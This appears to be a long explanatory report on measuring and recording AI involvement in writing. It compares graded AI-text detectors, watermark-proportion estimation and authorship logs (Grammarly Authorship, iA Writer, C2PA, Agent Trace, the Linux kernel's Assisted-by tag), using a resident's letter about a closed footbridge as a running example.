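The model has no access to the original, which limits what any score of this kind can mean. Suppose one resident writes the footbridge letter without mistakes, and another writes the same letter with three misspellings that a chatbot corrects. The finished letters are identical, so they must get the same score. The best possible score is the average amount of editing behind all texts that look like this one. If one such letter in ten had an amount of 0.3 and the rest had none, the right score would be 0.03. If nine in ten had that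 amount, the right score would be 0.27 for the same words. A graded classifier's scores therefore depend on the base rate of editing in its training data.

EditLens tracks the amount of polishing much better than a yes-or-no classifier. On Saha and Feizi's texts, Pangram's classifier nearly always scored close to 0 or 1, while EditLens's scores rose with the degree of polish. Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. EditLens's scores had a correlation of 0.80 with it, compared with 0.62 for Pangram's.

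The scores also changed as expected in other tests. One AI edit raised the score of a human text by 0.38 on average but hardly changed the score of a text that AI had already written. When human experts revised AI-written answers, the score fell in 89% of cases. The researchers ran 197 human texts through nine preset commands in Grammarly, a writing assistant. "Fix any mistakes" produced the lowest scores, and "Summarize this" and "Make it more detailed" produced the highest.

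In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, Shan, Lee and Hao (2026) independently tested two smaller versions of EditLens on a collection that included 273,420 AI-edited texts. Given one edited and one human text at random, the better version scored the edited one higher 97% of the time. Given one edited and one AI-generated text, it ranked them correctly only 85% of the time. The editing instructions came from the EditLens list, which may have inflated these results.

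A much simpler model had the opposite strengths. It used 14 measures of style, such as sentence length and variety of vocabulary, and got 80% of the human–edited pairs and 98% of the edited–generated pairs right. Averaging its scores with EditLens's raised the figures to 94% and 99%.

The difference arises because AI editing changes text in different ways from AI generation. In these tests, generated text had a much more varied vocabulary than human text. Edited text stayed close to its original on that measure but had a smaller proportion of content words, such as nouns and verbs. A single scale from "human" to "AI" is therefore a simplification. EditLens is weakest on the part of that scale that matters to the newspaper editor who wants to know whether a chatbot drafted a letter or only reworked it.

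### Word by word with MixDetect

A single score can't distinguish a text in which a chatbot lightly edited every sentence from one in which it rewrote only one paragraph. *MIXDETECT* (Bao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) scores each word separately to show the difference.

To make training labels, the software lines up each edited text with its original. It matches identical runs of words, then pairs the remaining words by their meaning in context, keeping them in order. Every word in the edited text gets one of three labels.

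| Label | What happened to the word | Did AI edit it? | Intensity of the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP | It comes unchanged from the original | No | None |
| SUBSTITUTE | It replaces a different word | Yes | 1 minus the similarity of the two words |
| INSERT | Nothing in the original corresponds to it | Yes | 1 |

If a chatbot changes "closed" to "shut" and the similarity is 0.8, the intensity is 0.2. If it adds the word "disgracefully", the intensity is 1.

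The model learns to predict, from the edited text alone, the probability that AI edited each word and how intense the edit was. Averaging these predictions over the text gives the scope Q, the share of words edited, and M, the average intensity among those words. The total is S = Q × M. A 100-word letter with 80 words edited at an intensity of 0.25 and another with 20 words edited at an intensity of 1 both have a total of 0.20, but Q is 80% for the first and 20% for the second.

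Bao and colleagues trained MixDetect on the EditLens data and tested it on texts held back from training. Given one edited and one unedited word at random, it scored the edited word higher 88.5% of the time. That figure pools words from all the texts, so part of it comes from telling edited texts from unedited ones. Within single texts, its average precision was 0.68, where 1 would mean that every edited word ranked above every unedited one. The intensity of individual edits was harder to predict. For substituted words, the correlation between predicted and actual intensity was only 0.38. A word-by-word map of the footbridge letter would probably mark several words wrongly.

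The totals are more reliable because many of the errors cancel out. They correlated at 0.86 with the totals computed from the originals. They also matched EditLens's ordering of different versions of the same text in 98% of comparisons, although this is weak confirmation because both models learned from the same data.

MixDetect scores AI editing much higher than human revision. Bao and colleagues tested 86 essays that people had drafted and then revised by hand, and both drafts averaged 0.011. Versions edited by AI averaged 0.594. When professional writers revised AI text, the score fell by 0.31 in the passages they changed, but also by 0.11 in the passages they did not change. A word's score therefore depends partly on the surrounding text, not only on how that word was written or edited.

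### Sorting texts into classes

Other classifiers sort texts into three or more groups. Thai and colleagues compared several of them with EditLens on texts that were human-written, AI-edited or fully generated. The table shows F1 scores out of 100. For each type of text, the score combines the share of those texts that the software finds with the share of texts it labels as that type that are labeled correctly.

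| Classifier | Human | AI-edited | AI-generated | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DetectAIve | 79.9 | 61.5 | 16.1 | 52.5 |
| Pangram | 76.4 | 43.2 | 89.0 | 69.5 |
| GPTZero | 77.3 | 50.9 | 89.8 | 72.7 |
| EditLens | 90.4 | 86.8 | 94.1 | 90.4 |

EditLens's average fell to 86.6 on emails, an unfamiliar kind of text, and to 85.0 on text from a model absent from its training. MixDetect scored 91.6 on the main test, 86.5 on emails and 89.3 on text from the unfamiliar model. Bao and colleagues report a large lead for MixDetect over EditLens on emails, but they used a smaller version of EditLens, which scored 67.4. The large version does as well as MixDetect on emails.

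GPTZero's low score for edited text may partly reflect a difference in definitions. Its three main classes are human, AI and mixed. *GPTZero* (Adam, Cui and colleagues, 2026) defines "polished" text as human text that a model has improved, and makes it a subclass of AI. Thai and colleagues counted only "mixed" as the right answer for edited text. If the version they tested already used this scheme, it could have lost points for classifying a polished letter as AI, as its makers intended.

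The mixed class resolves an ambiguity in yes-or-no classifiers, where a score of 50% could mean that half the text is certainly AI or that there is an even chance that all of it is. GPTZero reports its confidence separately and scores each sentence.

Adam and colleagues tested GPTZero on 4,631 texts that people wrote and AI polished. It labelled 4,175 of them polished, 247 AI, 205 human and 4 mixed, so it was correct for 90%. But GPTZero counts "polished" as part of its AI class, so it classed about 95% of these texts as AI. The researchers' definition of polished text also excludes texts that the model barely changed, so the result is weak evidence of how GPTZero would label a letter with three corrected spellings.

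Current classifiers have largely stopped mistaking lightly polished text for fully generated text, but they label polished text differently. In the NeurIPS chairs' small test, Pangram flagged none of the proofread passages. If a chatbot has polished a letter more thoroughly, one product could label it human, another "AI-assisted" and GPTZero AI. A reader who sees only the label can't compare results across products.

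*Beyond the Final Actor*, by Li, Sheng and colleagues, uses four classes that separate a text's creator from its editor. The classes distinguish a human text that AI polished from an AI text that somebody reworked to make it look human. Both mix human and AI work, but a school might accept the polished essay and punish the disguised one.

### Counting the watermarked tokens

A watermark key offers an alternative that doesn't depend on style. Detectors normally use the key to test whether a text contains any watermark. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Estimation of Watermark Proportions in Hybrid AI-Human Texts*, work out when the key can also be used to estimate the share of tokens that still carry the watermark.

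With some watermarks the share can't be recovered from any amount of text. One older design uses the key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words at each step and makes the green ones more likely. The detector sees only whether each token is green. Suppose half the vocabulary is green, and 60% of the tokens in a text are. Perhaps a fifth of the tokens are marked and all of those are green. Perhaps every token is marked, but the model had so little choice that the mark raised the green share only from 50% to 60%. With ε for the share of marked tokens and μ for the green share among them:

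observed green share = (1 − ε) × 0.5 + ε × μ

This is one equation with two unknowns, and the detector has no value for μ because μ depends on how freely the model could choose its words.

The Gumbel-max watermark avoids this problem because each token's score can be any number between 0 and 1. Unmarked tokens score below 0.1 in 10% of cases. A marked token that the model chose from two equally likely words scores below 0.1 in only 1% of cases. In 1,000 unmarked tokens, about 100 should therefore have low scores, compared with 10 in 1,000 marked ones. If a text has 55, the estimate is:

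ε = (100 − 55) / (100 − 10) = 50%

Li and colleagues' best method uses all the scores instead of only the low ones, and learns what marked scores look like from a comparable open model. They tested it on sets of 500 documents, each 500 tokens long, with known shares of marked tokens mixed in. For the Gumbel-max mark, the average error ranged from 0.4 to 7.5 percentage points, depending on the model, the type of text and how random the word choice was.

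Estimates are much rougher for short texts. If half of a text's tokens are marked and each marked token was a choice between two equally likely words, Li and colleagues' formula puts the smallest achievable standard error at about 1.6 divided by the square root of the number of tokens. That is 6 percentage points for an 800-token article and 17 for the 88-token footbridge letter, so if the estimate for the letter is 50%, the true share could easily be 20% or 80%.

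Another difficulty is that words for which the model had no alternative carry no mark, and the mathematical guarantee excludes them. The estimate for a proofread letter would therefore be close to zero.

The estimate also measures the share of scores left intact, which can differ from the share of words the chatbot wrote. Changing one word in ten throughout a chatbot's letter leaves about 59% of the scores intact, and so does replacing the last 41% of the letter. The chatbot wrote 90% of the words in the first case and 59% in the second.

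Li and colleagues did not test the marks that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI use. An average SynthID-Text score is ambiguous in the same way as a count of green words. An average first-round score of 0.55 could mean that 40% of the tokens are marked choices between two equally likely words, or that every token is marked and the model's most likely word typically had a probability of 89%. Comparing scores from different rounds might distinguish these cases, but that would need testing.

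### Finding where the marked words are

It is easier to estimate what share of a text came from AI than to identify which words did. In the Gumbel-max text where half of the tokens are marked choices between two equally likely words, even a token with the highest possible score has only a two-in-three chance of being marked, because unmarked tokens sometimes score that high as well. A thousand such tokens are still enough to estimate the share quite well.

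Runs of marked words are much easier to find than scattered ones, because a detector can add up their scores. Kirchenbauer and colleagues test every stretch of the text and pick the one with the strongest signal, so doubling the text roughly quadruples the work. Aaronson devised a faster search, and other methods learn as they move through the text or look for points where the scores change abruptly.

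These methods suit a report in which one section came from a chatbot much better than a polished letter, where the reworded phrases are scattered among the writer's own. Li and colleagues estimated the marked share by locating and counting marked tokens. With the Gumbel-max mark, the average error was between 8 and 28 percentage points, worse than their best direct estimate in every setting. They left out a method based on abrupt changes because it was inaccurate and too slow. Searching many stretches also raises the risk of a false alarm, as checking many keys does, so the threshold has to be stricter.

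### What "amount" means

Better software can't settle which amount to measure. The footbridge letter, for example, makes ten points by a rough count, including the missing pavement and the families who now drive. The one-sentence summary keeps four of them: the closure, the school run, the extra twenty minutes and the wish for a date. The Polish translation keeps all ten points but none of the words except the name Mill Lane.

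| Measure | Summary | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| Edit distance, as a share of the letter's 66 words | 92% | About 97% |
| Words in the new text that are not in the letter | 30% | Over 95% |
| Points lost from the letter | 60% | None |
| Points that AI added | None | None |

The translation and the summary are almost equally altered when measured by edit distance, but the translation contains more than three times as much AI when measured by new words. Only the summary lost content. AI supplied none of the ideas in either text, though its choice of what to leave out of the summary matters to readers interested in the pavement.

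The measures behind EditLens also give conflicting results. An embedding model that handles both languages well would place the Polish letter close to the English one, so cosine distance would count the translation as barely edited. Soft n-grams ignores deletions. Suppose the editor's chatbot cuts the letter to its final sentence, "I would like a date, even a bad one." Every remaining phrase is the resident's, so soft n-grams gives 0. MixDetect's labels also give 0, since each remaining word is a KEEP and deleted words get no label. Edit distance is 86%, and readers can no longer tell that the letter is about a bridge.

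None of these numbers is wrong, but each measures something different. A publisher worried about copyright needs to know who chose the words, while a newspaper worried about invented facts needs to know which points AI added. None of these tools can measure the latter, because it depends on what the resident told the chatbot. If she typed one line and the model made up the daughter, the daughter would look like any other fact in the letter.

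A graded score should therefore come with the name of its measure. Without it, readers can't interpret "40% AI", even from software such as Pangram's that reports separate fractions for human, AI-assisted and AI-generated text.

### Who runs the tests

Three of the four researchers behind EditLens work at Pangram, and their test ranks EditLens far above GPTZero. Staff at GPTZero wrote most of the GPTZero paper, and their tests rank GPTZero first or tied for first on every kind of text. The widest gap was on AI text disguised by paraphrasing tools, where GPTZero caught 93.5% and Pangram 49.7%. GPTZero's makers had trained it on output from the paraphrasing tools they used in the test. On ordinary essays, both products were 99.8% accurate.

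On its website, GPTZero also says it leads a benchmark from Chicago Booth, a business school, with 99.5% accuracy against Pangram's 99.1%. The difference is four texts in a thousand, which matters little to a customer whose texts differ from the benchmark's.

The vendors' figures may all be accurate, but whoever designs a test also chooses the texts, the versions of rival tools and what counts as a right answer. Adam and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of a standard test encourages cherry-picking, and they call for a regularly updated public benchmark. Until one exists, results such as Shan and colleagues' deserve more weight than either company's, though Shan and colleagues didn't test the largest version of EditLens or any version of GPTZero.

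### Writers whom the tests leave out

People writing in a second language have the most to lose from errors, but none of the tests of EditLens, MixDetect or GPTZero gives a separate error rate for them. GPTZero's test on 24 languages doesn't measure this, because a Polish writer's text in Polish is a different case from their text in English.

A low overall error rate can hide a much higher rate for one group of writers. Suppose 5% of the human texts in a test come from second-language writers, and the classifier wrongly flags 10% of theirs and 0.5% of everyone else's. The overall false positive rate is just under 1%, but second-language writers are 20 times as likely as the others to be wrongly flagged. Bao and colleagues warn that MixDetect's results may vary with language and writing style, and say that nobody should base a decision about misconduct on it alone.

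The human examples in the EditLens data date from before chatbots, so people who have since picked up habits from AI prose may also get higher scores, even if they have never used a chatbot. This could happen to someone who reads chatbot prose all day, or to a student whose teacher recommends the tidy structure that models favour. If many people's writing shifts in this way, the false positive rate will rise, but the published figure will stay the same because it comes from old texts.

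Nobody has measured how large this effect is. Researchers would need recent texts that they know were written without AI, and they can't use a classifier to check its own errors. They would need texts with a reliable log of the writing, but such a log would already show how much of the text came from AI, so no estimate would be needed.

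## Recording edits and certifying human writing

Software can already log prose and program code as someone writes them, and the tools for code are more developed. The logs differ in how finely they divide the text and in who vouches for them.

### The footbridge letter in a writing tool

The writing-software company Grammarly launched a logging tool called Authorship in August 2024, mainly for students who want to show that an essay is their own work. Grammarly (2024) says Authorship sorts words by origin as they enter the document, rather than analysing the finished text. It needs access to the browser's clipboard to recognise passages copied from ChatGPT, Claude or Wikipedia.

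If the resident turns on Authorship in Google Docs before writing to her newspaper, what the editor sees will depend on how the text got into the document.

| How the words enter the document | How Authorship classes them |
|---|---|
| She types them | Typed |
| She types them and accepts ordinary spelling suggestions | Typed, then edited without generative AI |
| She has Grammarly's AI rewrite them | Modified with generative AI |
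| She pastes ChatGPT's version | Copied from an AI source |
| She pastes it from a private browsing window | Copied from an unknown source |
| She reads ChatGPT's version on her phone and types it in | Typed |

The log stays encrypted on her computer until she asks for a report. The report shows her total writing time, colours the text by origin and can replay the whole session. She can review it before sending the editor a link, which she can later withdraw. The letter itself doesn't link to the report, so the newspaper's readers will never see it.

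The editor has to trust Grammarly to sort the text correctly, and for a while it mislabelled text rewritten by its own AI tool, "Humanizer". Plagiarism Today's *How Grammarly Launders AI-Generated Content* (2025) describes how the Authorship report listed this text as "Typed by a Human" and coloured it green, with only a subheading mentioning Grammarly's AI. The company has since changed the display, according to Plagiarism Today's *Grammarly Updates Authorship, Improves Labeling* (2025). Authorship seems to work better in ordinary cases. In a trial by Tech & Learning, it correctly identified typed text and pasted AI text.

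iA Writer, a text editor, keeps a finer record and makes a smaller claim for it. It stores authorship in a block at the end of the file, which *Markdown Annotations* describes as a list of character ranges for each author, plus a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the text. Each range has a starting point and a length. If a chatbot corrected the three misspellings in the footbridge letter, and iA Writer credited each replaced word to it, the ranges would be:

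| Author | Ranges (start, length) |
|---|---|
| Human | 0,38; 46,140; 191,73; 272,67 |
| AI | 38,8; 186,5; 264,8 |

The first AI range is the eight letters of "February", which come after the first 38 characters. In total the chatbot supplied 21 of the 339 characters, or 6%.

If the resident opens the file in another program and adds a word near the top, every later range points to the wrong letters. iA explains that the hash then no longer matches and iA Writer warns her. But the hash can't prove to anyone else who wrote the text, because anyone can compute a new one, and the app has a command for transferring passages from one author to another. According to iA's *Authorship*, the app also removes the block when she exports the letter to Word, PDF, HTML or Markdown.

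The editor who receives the letter therefore sees no record, which suits the tool's purpose. The developer's App Store notes describe the colouring of AI text as a game in which the writer has had help and should "now make it your own".

### Signed actions in C2PA

Signed metadata fixes one weakness of iA Writer's block, because altering a signed record breaks its signature. A C2PA manifest describes a file's history as a list of actions with standard names, such as created, opened, edited and translated. An action can also carry a source type from a list that IPTC maintains, which has separate entries for content made by a trained model and for a mixture of such content with other material.

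If the resident saves her letter as a PDF in a program that supports the standard, and an AI service then translates it, the program's manifest would list one action, "created". The service's manifest would name the first file as an ingredient, then list "opened" and "translated", with the source type for a trained model. Each company signs its own manifest, so a reader with checking software could see both steps and who signed for them, which is far more than a watermark reveals about the translation.

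The resident signs nothing, and a valid signature shows only which company made the statements. If she retyped a chatbot's letter displayed on her phone, the program, unable to detect the copying, would record that she created the letter and sign that record.

Most records will be less detailed than this example, because the EU's code requires only a signed, time-stamped statement of whether content is AI-generated or manipulated. The code doesn't name C2PA, but IPTC says it is the only technology that meets this description. The code also asks companies to keep existing marks on content that users put into their systems, where technically feasible, and to prohibit users from deliberately removing metadata.

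In plain text, the record has to be stored in invisible characters that the standard provides, one for each byte. The footbridge letter has 336 visible characters. If its record took 5,000 bytes, the letter would be 5,336 characters long, 94% of them invisible, and a web form with a 2,000-character limit would reject it.

Copying the whole letter would copy its record too. If someone copied only two sentences, the record might not come with them. If it did, the check would fail because the hash covers the whole letter, even though both sentences were exactly as the resident wrote them.

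### Attribution by line in software

Programmers have an easier time because they already keep their work in version-control systems, mainly Git, which records who changed each line and when. Git's "blame" command shows who last changed a line but not whether a person or an AI agent wrote it. *Agent Trace*, a specification proposed by the AI code editor company Cursor, adds that information.

An Agent Trace record, as Morph describes it, lists files, the AI conversations that changed each file, and the line ranges each conversation produced. For every range, it gives the model and labels the contributor as human, AI, mixed or unknown. It also links to the conversation, so a reviewer can read what the developer asked for. A hash of the lines helps tools find them again when someone moves them to another file.

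The specification lets each tool choose how to store its records. The *agent-trace CLI* writes its log to the developer's own computer and shares it through Git notes, which are comments attached to a saved change without altering it. *git-ai* also records authorship in notes but keeps the conversations on the developer's machine or, for teams, in a store that filters out secrets and personal details. *agentdiff* signs each record. Git doesn't include notes by default when a developer uploads work, so copying a project can lose its records.

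None of this is routine yet. In April 2026 the consultancy Thoughtworks rated Agent Trace "Assess" and reported early interest from teams that needed better traceability (*Agent Trace*, 2026).

Recording edits by line range would work badly for letters. A line of code is short and usually does one thing, while a text file may store a whole paragraph as one line. The footbridge letter would be a single line, so three corrected spellings would probably be enough to label the whole letter "mixed".

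### The Linux kernel's Assisted-by tag

The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, has tried a much simpler record on a large scale. Its policy on AI tools, which took effect with Linux 7.0 in 2026, asked contributors who had used them to add a line beginning "Assisted-by" to each patch they submitted for review. Sasha Levin, who pushed for the policy, had promised to document it without committing to enforce it, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026).

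By July the maintainers were arguing about the purpose of the line, which had to name the AI tool and model version. Christian Brauner (2026) objected on the kernel's mailing list that this turned the project's history into free advertising for AI companies, while most people outside the core group disclosed nothing. He proposed a plain "Assisted-by: LLM" (large language model), though he would have preferred to drop disclosure altogether. The next day Jeff Layton submitted a patch to drop it, arguing that compliance was patchy and nobody had explained why the project wanted the information.

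Some maintainers did want to know when a patch involved a model. Greg Kroah-Hartman replied that he wanted a signal so that he could review the patch accordingly, and that the tag was already useful in his parts of the kernel. Laurent Pinchart used the information to decide how and how soon to review a patch, but he needed it only when the patch arrived, and any readable form would do. Layton then suggested putting it in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches and doesn't become part of the permanent history. Lorenzo Stoakes (2026) preferred a standard tag because reviewers can search for it and see it at once. Another developer cared only whether the patch was good.

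Boris Burkov (2026) asked how much help ought to trigger the tag, and listed seven degrees:

1. A model writes the patch from a single request.
2. A model writes it and the developer checks every line.
3. A model helps to explore possible designs, and the developer writes the patch.
4. A model helps to find or reproduce the bug, and the developer writes the fix.
5. A model reviews a patch that the developer wrote.
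6. A model explains existing code to the developer.
7. The developer learns something from the AI summary above a web search.

Burkov tagged the first two groups but not the third, fourth or fifth, because tagging those too would cover nearly every patch and make the distinction meaningless. Steven Rostedt had suggested a different rule in 2025, according to the Linux news site LWN. It would require disclosure whenever AI had created an algorithm. That could include some patches in Burkov's third group that contain no AI-written lines.

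The project adopted Brauner's shorter tag, then dropped it too in October. About 10% of the changes in the Linux 7.3 development cycle (1,884 of 18,533) carried the tag, according to Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026). At a meeting of about 30 leading developers in Prague, Dave Airlie guessed that roughly 90% of contributors used language models. Some contributors had never read the rule, and others didn't disclose their use partly because they feared a backlash.

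Airlie's guess was about people, but if it also applied to patches, about 16,680 of the 18,533 changes involved AI, and 14,796 of those had no tag. A missing tag would then lower the probability of AI involvement from 90% to 89%. Even if only half of the changes had involved AI, an untagged one would still have had a 44% chance of involving it.

Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that Kroah-Hartman now supported removing the tag requirement, while Pinchart still wanted clear expectations about AI use. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and leads its development, replied that developers have to understand what they submit, whichever tools they use. The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* no longer includes the section that required the tag. A human must still review all AI-generated code, sign the patch and take full responsibility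 for it, much as an editor does under European law.

LPAR's blog post *Corporate Linux* (2026) objects that nobody will be able to trace defects to AI code or show which parts of the kernel are protected by copyright. The first complaint has some merit, because cover letters don't enter the permanent history, and researchers who later want to compare defect rates will lose even a partial record. The second overrates the tag, which applied to a whole patch and, unlike an Agent Trace record, never identified the AI-written lines.

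### Declaring the kind of help

A tag that lists the kind of help could have stayed informative for longer. When Jonathan Corbet (2026) submitted the shorter tag for approval, Konstantin Ryabitsev showed in a reply that an AI agent can easily add the uses itself, such as "design, codegen, tests". One developer argued that reviewers mainly need to know what the model did, since that affects how they read the patch.

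The earlier assumption that 5% of letters are untouched, 65% lightly edited and 30% mostly generated gives an estimate of the gain. If all the writers are honest, a declaration of whether AI was involved supplies 0.29 bits on average. A declaration with those three grades supplies 1.14 bits, about four times as much. Most of the difference comes from separating lightly edited letters from mostly generated ones.

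IBM's AI Attribution Toolkit applies the same idea to any kind of work. The writer answers questions about how much AI contributed, whether it changed the style or the content, who took the initiative and whether a person reviewed the result. The toolkit turns the answers into a short standard statement. For the footbridge letter, it could label the correction as mostly human with stylistic edits and the draft as mostly AI with new content.

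Medical journals use a looser form of disclosure. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many of them follow, asks authors to describe AI use in both the cover letter and the paper. Help with writing goes in the acknowledgements, and help with data analysis goes in the methods section. About nine in ten biomedical papers showed signs of AI by the end of 2025, so if all authors complied, nearly every paper would include a statement, and only the details of the statements would distinguish one paper from another.

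Compliance is poor wherever researchers or organisers could compare declarations with other evidence. Airlie guessed that about one in nine AI-assisted kernel changes carried the tag, and Russell and colleagues found disclosure even rarer in the flagged newspaper articles they read. Both comparisons depend on an estimate of how much AI was actually used, but the gaps are too large for errors in those estimates to explain.

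More detailed forms won't fix this alone. Disclosure reduces trust in the writer, as Schilke and Reimann found, and leaving an edit undisclosed usually has no consequences. A form with four questions also takes longer to fill in than a tag. Few kernel maintainers had been asking for declarations, and the kernel's experience suggests that declarations work best when the reader asks for them at a point where the answer affects a decision, such as which patches a maintainer reviews first.

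### Certifying the human text

At the Prague meeting, Thomas Gleixner half-joked that the kernel should have a "Not-assisted-by" tag instead. Arnd Bergmann said one would be useful for deciding whom to spend time helping. The idea makes sense because a mark on the rarer kind of text gives more information each time it appears.

In January 2025 the Authors Guild, the main professional association for American writers, launched a certification of this kind for books, called "Human Authored". An author registers a title, signs a licence agreement and receives a logo for the cover, and readers can look the book up in a public database. The words must be the author's, but using AI for spell-checking or research doesn't disqualify a book.

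If letters to newspapers were eligible for certification, the resident's letter would still qualify after a chatbot corrected her spelling. It would probably also qualify if she asked Claude for the best arguments for reopening the bridge and then wrote the letter herself. The polished version would not qualify, and neither would Claude's Polish translation, even though the complaint and the details about her daughter and the missing pavement came from her.

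The Guild doesn't ask for a writing log, so its certification relies on the author's promise under a contract. That is better than no statement, because a dishonest author has to sign a false statement instead of just leaving out a true one, and the Guild can withdraw the logo.

The logo's reliability depends on how many people lie. If 50 of 1,000 letters are unassisted and all 50 of their writers claim the logo, then 50 false claims from the other 950 writers, about one in 19, are enough to make half the logos wrong. If one in 100 of those writers lies, about 84% of the logos are right. The kernel's contributors omitted the AI tag far more often than one time in 19, but people who omit a tag might hesitate to sign a false declaration. Nobody has good data on how many would hesitate, and the temptation to lie grows with the value of the logo.

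A missing logo should not count against a book. The Guild launched the scheme for its own members, who number in the thousands, while publishers and self-publishing authors release millions of books. Even if every member registered every title, most books written without a chatbot would have no logo.

### Retyping, borrowed ideas and denial

Retyping a chatbot's essay by hand defeats every log described here. At 40 words a minute, a 600-word essay takes 15 minutes. Grammarly would class it as typed, iA Writer would attribute it to the human, and a C2PA program would sign a record of its creation. Programmers have less reason to retype AI output, because an agent edits the files directly and its edits are logged automatically, but code copied out by hand would still count as human.

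Replaying the edit log partly helps to detect retyped AI text, because people who are composing usually pause, go back and change their minds, so a steady run of finished sentences looks suspicious. But a patient cheat can pause on purpose, and an honest writer who drafts on paper produces the same steady run when she types it up. A watermark is a better complement to the log. Retyping leaves the words unchanged, so a watermarked 800-token essay copied from Claude would keep its full-strength mark, even though the log showed a person typing it. A cheat who reworded the essay while typing would weaken the mark, but would also be doing more of the writing.

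A keystroke log doesn't record where ideas came from. In Burkov's third and fourth degrees, a model suggests the design or finds the bug and a person writes the code, so any line-by-line record would look fully human. Only the writer can disclose that kind of help. For many purposes this doesn't matter; a publisher with a copyright question, for example, needs to know who wrote the words. When it does matter, talking to the writer works better than a log. A teacher can ask a pupil to explain the argument, and a kernel maintainer can ask why a patch takes a lock in one place and not another, which is close to Torvalds's test of whether contributors understand their code.

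Declarations can also be false. A developer discussing enforcement on the kernel list pointed out that a contributor can deny using a model even when the patch shows many signs of it, and that no definite proof exists. The usual reply is that others can hold the writer to a declaration. Kroah-Hartman made that point in July, before he changed his mind, when he said that people who lied when asked would be responsible for it. Holding people to their word works in a project where contributors return every few weeks and have reputations to protect, but it works much less well for a stranger's letter to a newspaper.

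Logs reduce the need to rely on a writer's word only if the writer can't edit them. Writers can edit iA Writer's record by design, and they can edit a local Agent Trace log unless the tool signs each entry, as *agentdiff* does. Even a signed entry records only what passed through the tool.

### The cost to writers

A complete log also reveals how the writer worked. Grammarly's report includes the time spent and, in the replay, every sentence the writer abandoned. The company says writers are in control because they choose whether to turn Authorship on, and Grammarly's *Authorship* says that it doesn't send reports to professors automatically. But the version for Canvas, a system that universities use to collect assignments, "monitors a student's writing activity" and can submit the report with the work, according to St. John's University's *What is Grammarly Authorship LTI in Canvas?*. If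 a course requires the report, students must accept monitoring or lose marks.

Voluntary logs can become compulsory in practice. If 27 pupils in a class of 30 attach one, a teacher will wonder about the other three, who may have written in a notebook or may object to being recorded. Schools can best protect these pupils by accepting other evidence, such as handwritten notes, earlier drafts or a short conversation.

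Programmers face a similar problem, because a prompt can reveal a customer's name or an unreleased product. For this reason, *git-ai* keeps conversations out of the shared code and stores only pointers to them, while *agentdiff* puts an excerpt of the prompt in the permanent record.

Edit records and certification most disadvantage people who need help with wording. A pupil who writes an essay in Polish and pastes in Claude's English translation gets a report showing an essay copied from an AI source. The report is accurate, but a teacher who looks only at its colour coding will draw the wrong conclusion about whose work it is. A writer with dyslexia who dictates into one program and pastes the text into another may appear to have copied from an unknown source. The "Human Authored" certification allows spelling help, which is enough for many of these writers, but not AI translation.

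A log can also help the same people if it starts early enough. If the pupil types her Polish draft in the same document, the replay shows her developing the argument in her own words before any AI text appears. No classifier or watermark could defend her this way, because both would examine only the English. Schools that want process logs could therefore ask for the draft in whatever language the pupil wrote it, and treat translation as a permitted kind of help. Grammarly's categories don't separate translation from ghostwriting by themselves. They distinguish typed from pasted text and one source from another, but a translation and a ghostwritten essay are both pasted.
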